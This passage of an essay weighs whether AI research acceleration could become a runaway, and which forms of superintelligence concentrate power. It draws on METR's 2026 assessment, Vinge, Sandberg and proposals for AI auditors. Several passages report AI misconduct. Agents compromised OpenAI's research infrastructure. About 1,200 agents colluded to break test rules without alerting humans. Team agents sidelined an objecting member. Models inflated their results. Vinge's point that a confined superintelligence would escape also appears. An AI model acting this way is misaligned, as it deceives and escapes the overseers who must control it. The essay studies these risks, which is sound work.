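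However, timing people on long tasks is expensive. For an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. Tasks that call for judgement are a more serious gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Choosing a research direction is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program, and nobody can yet check such choices automatically.

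### From a speed-up to a runaway

These tests cover pieces of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on the whole research process. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

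This is the best public evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

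Even a large speed-up does not imply a runaway. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If each generation of models would take a year without AI's help, a constant speed-up of 1.7 would cut that to about seven months for every generation. If each new generation instead multiplied the speed by another 1.7, the generations would take about 7 months, then 4, then 2½, and infinitely many would fit into about 17 months. In practice, training and testing would limit how short a generation could get long before then. METR's estimate covers roughly one year at one company, so it cannot distinguish between these two patterns.

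Forecasters fill this gap with different assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that each advance takes far more resources than the last, so better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace.

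Naam wrote before METR's assessment, and his claim that progress was not accelerating now looks doubtful. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased Anthropic models. But Naam's main point is about how much further progress each gain makes possible, which no public measurement settles. The forecasts for 2027 seem possible to me only as extrapolations, because there is still little evidence that gains compound.

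### Does a close race rule out a local runaway?

If one laboratory could easily pull far ahead of the others, one might expect to see a large lead by now. On RSI Bench, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7% and Anthropic's best model scored 27.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier than GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%. At that rate of improvement, the 2.3-point gap between the two companies equals about two weeks of progress.

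Hanson's view explains this well. Researchers change jobs, companies buy similar chips, and rivals learn from a published result what is possible, even when they don't learn how to do it. But the scores come from public models, and the strongest models are internal. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it has useful knowledge that its rivals lack. METR's figures do not settle whether Anthropic is pulling ahead. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9, but it thought the difference might come from how the companies' models score on benchmarks.

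A short lead in time can also become a large lead in ability. If AI ability doubles every year, a company that is three months ahead has AI about 19% better than its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same three-month lead makes its AI eight times better. The follower would still reach each level three months later, unless the leader used its advantage to stop it. A close race today is therefore weak evidence against a local runaway, although it raises the chance that several laboratories would accelerate at nearly the same time.

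Small leads are also easy to lose. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause was about as long as the lead that the RSI Bench scores suggest.

### Observations that would decide the matter

METR could repeat its assessment after each new generation of models. If AI's contribution rose from 1.7 to 3, then 5, while the stock of chips grew no faster than before, the software loop would be compounding. If it stayed near 2, AI would have helped research substantially without starting runaway improvement. Companies would need to report their computing power too, since a laboratory that doubles its chips every year could appear to have self-improving AI.

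A company could test whether people are still necessary by giving the same research programme and computing budget to agents alone and to researchers with agents. Lifland and colleagues' definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher suggests a threshold, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The programme should include pre-training and the choice of what to study, because agents could do better on short, checkable tasks and still need people for the rest of the research. Independent reviewers would also have to rerun the experiments, because both models in Epoch's test inflated their results.

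The best measure of one laboratory's lead over another is the number of months between their internal models reaching the same level. If this lag stayed constant or shrank while progress accelerated, knowledge would still be spreading too quickly for one system to pull far ahead. If the lag grew even though the followers had as many chips as the leader, the leader would be benefiting from something it had learned and kept secret, which a local runaway requires.

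## Which account is safer, and who would hold power

If one laboratory did pull far ahead, its owners or its AI could gain power over everyone else. In 1993, Vinge saw few ways to prevent this. He expected bans to fail, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever adopts it. He also thought that a confined superintelligence would escape. Building rules into it would not help, in his view, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous design. He thought people could still influence how the change began.

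### Augmented people or designed machines

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be clearly safer than AI, because it lets people take part in the change. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, remember their history and treat unaltered people kindly. But he was sure only that IA might give people more options. IA for individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". Augmented people would keep motives that evolved when losing a contest could mean death, so he thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign.

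In 2005, Vinge credited this argument to his friend Mike Gannis. In Vinge's paraphrase, humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", while designed machines could be much less destructive. Gannis also joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge took the rest of the argument seriously.

Gannis was right about humans, but his argument assumes that designers can choose what a machine wants and will choose well. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. If so, a machine with no aggression of its own could still serve aggressive owners. The phrase "from scratch" also describes present-day AI poorly, because developers train it on human writing, which contains plenty of rivalry and deceit, and then reward it for succeeding at tasks.

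Vinge suggested two remedies for the danger of an augmented elite. Nobody could stop secret military research on IA, so he wanted much more public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it, partly so that many thoughtful people could follow events and offer advice. Wide access would make a small elite less likely, but it would also help people who want to do harm. Vinge acknowledged this problem in 2012, when he described technology as a race between "Makers" and "Breakers".

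### When the first users pull ahead

Sandberg's 1998 comment on how technologies spread is relevant to whether wide access would work. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first among enthusiasts and rich buyers, then quickly, until most people who want them have them. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when few people other than the rich owned one. By 1998, a sizeable share of the population had one, and owning one no longer signalled status.

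Critics of genetic enhancement feared that it would create a hereditary upper class. Sandberg answered that such differences take a human generation to appear, so the treatment would have to spread extremely slowly to create such a class.

IA could leave later buyers further behind. Suppose a brain implant takes ten years to spread from its first buyers to most of the population. If a better model comes out every twenty years, most people catch up before it arrives. But if a better one comes out every year, most people are always ten models behind, and the first buyers can use each model to help design the next. Vinge's second remedy would work only if new models reached most people faster as the technology sped up.

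Sandberg also asked what would let the first owner of a technology dominate everyone else. He named four conditions:

1. No other technology can stop it, even by simple means such as hiding or infiltration.
2. The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing something similar.
3. The owner can detect such attempts.
4. The owner is willing to use it for domination, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

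Nuclear weapons failed this test, since the United States had them first but could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected superintelligence to fail it too, because rival groups and early prototypes would already exist. The close race between AI companies in 2026 fits his expectation. But a superhuman AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might be very good at finding and disrupting rival projects, which could help its owner meet the second and third conditions.

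AI also differs from the mobile phone in who controls it. People usually use a company's AI over the internet, and the company can withdraw their access or keep its best model for itself. A few organisations could therefore control AI even if billions of people used it.

### Merged minds and nationalist crowds

Making a whole population superhuman together would avoid creating a small elite, but critics feared that the members would lose their individuality. In 1998 the science-fiction writer David Brin disliked the idea of a single vast being that absorbs everyone "and proceeds to think just one thought at a time". Such a being would also lose the disagreements that help groups catch mistakes. In his novel *Earth*, Brin preferred a version in which people stay individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness.

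Chislenko feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a reference to the *Star Trek* race that absorbs individuals into a collective. He wanted something more like a free market, with many different goals, voluntary coordination and safeguards. He did not expect this to happen by itself, so he called for research on contracts, secure communication and systems of many agents.

Vinge was hopeful about very large groups with a broad range of members, but in 2012 he warned about a nationalistic group mind in a large country. A government might encourage one by partly separating its citizens from the rest of the network, and the group could then take the original policies further than the government intended. He also worried that members would leave moral decisions to the group. Vinge's warning seems the most realistic of the three fears, since such a group requires no merging of brains, only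 phones, a shared grievance and a few million people.

Heylighen notes that both left and right have opposed theories of society as an organism. Marxists object that these theories ignore conflict and oppression, while supporters of free markets see them as an excuse for totalitarian rule. In *The superorganism*, published on Principia Cybernetica Web in 2000, he answered the second objection with three main arguments.

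He first noted that as societies become more complex, people can choose among more occupations and ways of life, and global integration makes it harder for any one organisation to dominate the rest. This trend has been less reliable since then. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, found that in every year from 2006 to 2024, more countries lost freedom than gained it.

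His second argument was that totalitarian systems work badly because they lack feedback. Soviet planners gave orders from the top and learned too little about the results, so they could not even work out how many left shoes people needed. Lack of feedback is a good reason to expect poor performance, but the Soviet Union still lasted about seventy years.

The third argument uses Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a system can control its surroundings only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it meets. Ant colonies, for example, find food more efficiently when some ants leave the marked trail. Heylighen concluded that a global organism would do best if people developed freely and made their own decisions. But a society could also get the variety it needs from many different AI systems, and then it would not need free people to supply it.

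*The Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web adds that no person, organisation or computer would be in control. *Large Machines in the Global Brain*, however, argues that the network's largest nodes must eventually be machines, and that their size would give them a strong influence on the network's values. Whoever owned those machines might therefore have a good deal of control.

### Courts and auditors for AI

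Evans and colleagues accept that most members of a future society would be machines, and propose governing it through institutions. They compare the usual way of training AI, in which people correct a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and argue that such correction cannot work for billions of agents. Human societies do not rely on everyone being virtuous. A court, for example, works because the judge, lawyers and jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

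They want AI systems to check one another in a similar way. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether risk assessments by a government agency's AI meet constitutional standards. "Power must check power", they write, and no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. People would remain involved, with roles alongside the agents.

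The comparison with a court omits the fact that courts restrict who may fill each role. A judge may not try a relative's case, for example. If copies of one model acted as judge, lawyers and jury, they might all miss the same thing. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, shares this concern and adds that an agent that can be copied or replaced has little reason to protect its reputation. He therefore proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. They would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, and an identifiable person or organisation would answer for each agent.

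Experiments so far suggest that good institutions will not form by themselves. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks asked for business proposals and were based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software projects, including one to design a treatment policy for patients who might have sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

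On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more tasks, but 2.3 points remained when the researchers left refusals out. On a plan for growing a social media company, the single agent scored 6.5 and the team 3.4.

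The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits that applied to the whole problem. Second, when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so its objection never reached the final proposal. Simple forms of review did not eliminate the gap.

The researchers built the tasks to set profit against ethics, and they do not claim that every model behaves this way. The models are also old by late 2026 standards. The experiment is evidence against assuming that a team will behave well because each member does so alone. It does not test what Evans and colleagues propose, because the agents in each team shared one goal, whereas Evans and colleagues want auditors with a different mandate from the systems they audit. But it does suggest that an auditor would need the power to stop a decision, since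 a team can ignore an objection.

A real case supports the same conclusion. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately organised themselves and broke the rules of a test, and that investigators found none that had alerted a human.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists failed coordination, conflict and collusion as risks that evaluators cannot assess by studying a single model. A superhuman group may also be hard to recognise. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, with no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters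 of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

One proposal is to use several layers of defence, so that one can hold when another fails. Agents would trade with each other in markets separated from the open internet and the real financial system, and people would check certain actions before they took effect outside these markets. The outer layers are monitoring and regulation. But agents are most useful when they can act in the world, so companies that relax the rules will gain an advantage over those that keep them. Vinge made the same objection to rules for a single machine.

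Tomašev and colleagues also describe a network that hires people for narrow expert or physical tasks while it sets the objectives itself. People would still be in the loop, but as contractors. Evans and colleagues' promise that humans stay in the loop therefore means little unless people keep deciding what the system is for.

### Would institutions still need people?

In 1993 Vinge repeated Drexler's grim remark that nanotechnology could do so much that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar worry into a detailed argument that does not require any AI to seize power.

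They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems cannot run without people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and spend most of it, so companies make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs human guards, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

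If AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, each company has a reason to use it, and less money reaches people. Each government has a similar reason to automate its offices and army. People might get richer for a while even as they lost influence, because the economy would grow fast and some of the gains would reach them through investments or state support. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, until even basic goods became hard to afford.

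This is a serious challenge to the proposal of Evans and colleagues, because checks between institutions do not necessarily favour people. A labour department's AI and a company's AI could restrain each other perfectly while both stopped serving workers' interests. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the hope for checks and balances by pointing out that companies have often used their wealth to influence governments, so influence between institutions can as easily be harmful as helpful. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

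Evans and colleagues appeal to the founders of the United States, citing the 1788 essay Federalist No. 51. The essay describes dependence on the people as the primary control on government, and checks between branches as "auxiliary precautions". Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments could lose their dependence on the people, which more auditors would not restore.

Their main historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in rich democracies live largely on state payments, yet governments find it very hard to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Laws and habits can therefore outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them, at least while human officials and soldiers would still enforce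 an election result. No country has tried to remain a democracy without needing its people for anything, so history cannot settle whether democracy would survive that.

Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who are losing their incomes may strike, riot or vote for parties that restrict AI, any of which could interrupt it. Such scenarios are most plausible if people stay comfortable while their influence declines, since they would then have little reason to resist until resistance no longer worked.

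Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the decline in human influence, for example through AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that represent individual people. They expect limits on AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them when others don't may fall behind.

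The individual account is more dangerous because it could remove a limit on power. Ambitious people have always needed others to work and fight for them, but an augmented elite, or the owner of one obedient superintelligence, might not.

### What each side would have to show

| What becomes superhuman | Who could hold power | What its supporters would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | The machine or its owners | It accepts correction from people far less able than itself, and its owners answer to outsiders |
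| Augmented individuals | The first users | Each improvement reaches most people before the next one arrives |
| A network of people | The majority, or whoever runs the network | Members can disagree or leave without losing their livelihood |
| A society of AI agents | The owners of the largest systems, or no person at all | The agents together behave at least as well as one agent alone, and people can overrule them |

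Researchers could test the last row now. Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents the same tasks under different rules and scoring what they achieve separately from whether they keep to human purposes. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which agents write their own rules for sharing a resource, but each group has only five members.

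A more direct test of Evans and colleagues' idea would repeat Shen and colleagues' experiment with an auditor that could block proposals and came from another company's model family. The auditor would have to close the ethical gap without blocking most of the useful work. The researchers would then replace the auditor with a copy of the model being audited. If the gap reopened, safety would depend on several independent AI developers.

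A test of whether people can overrule a society of agents requires cases in which all the AI systems agree on a decision and the people affected disagree with it. If the decision changed, and the change lasted after the agents carried it out, people would still hold some power. The test would be most informative in places that no longer depended on those people's work or taxes, because elsewhere that dependence could explain the result.
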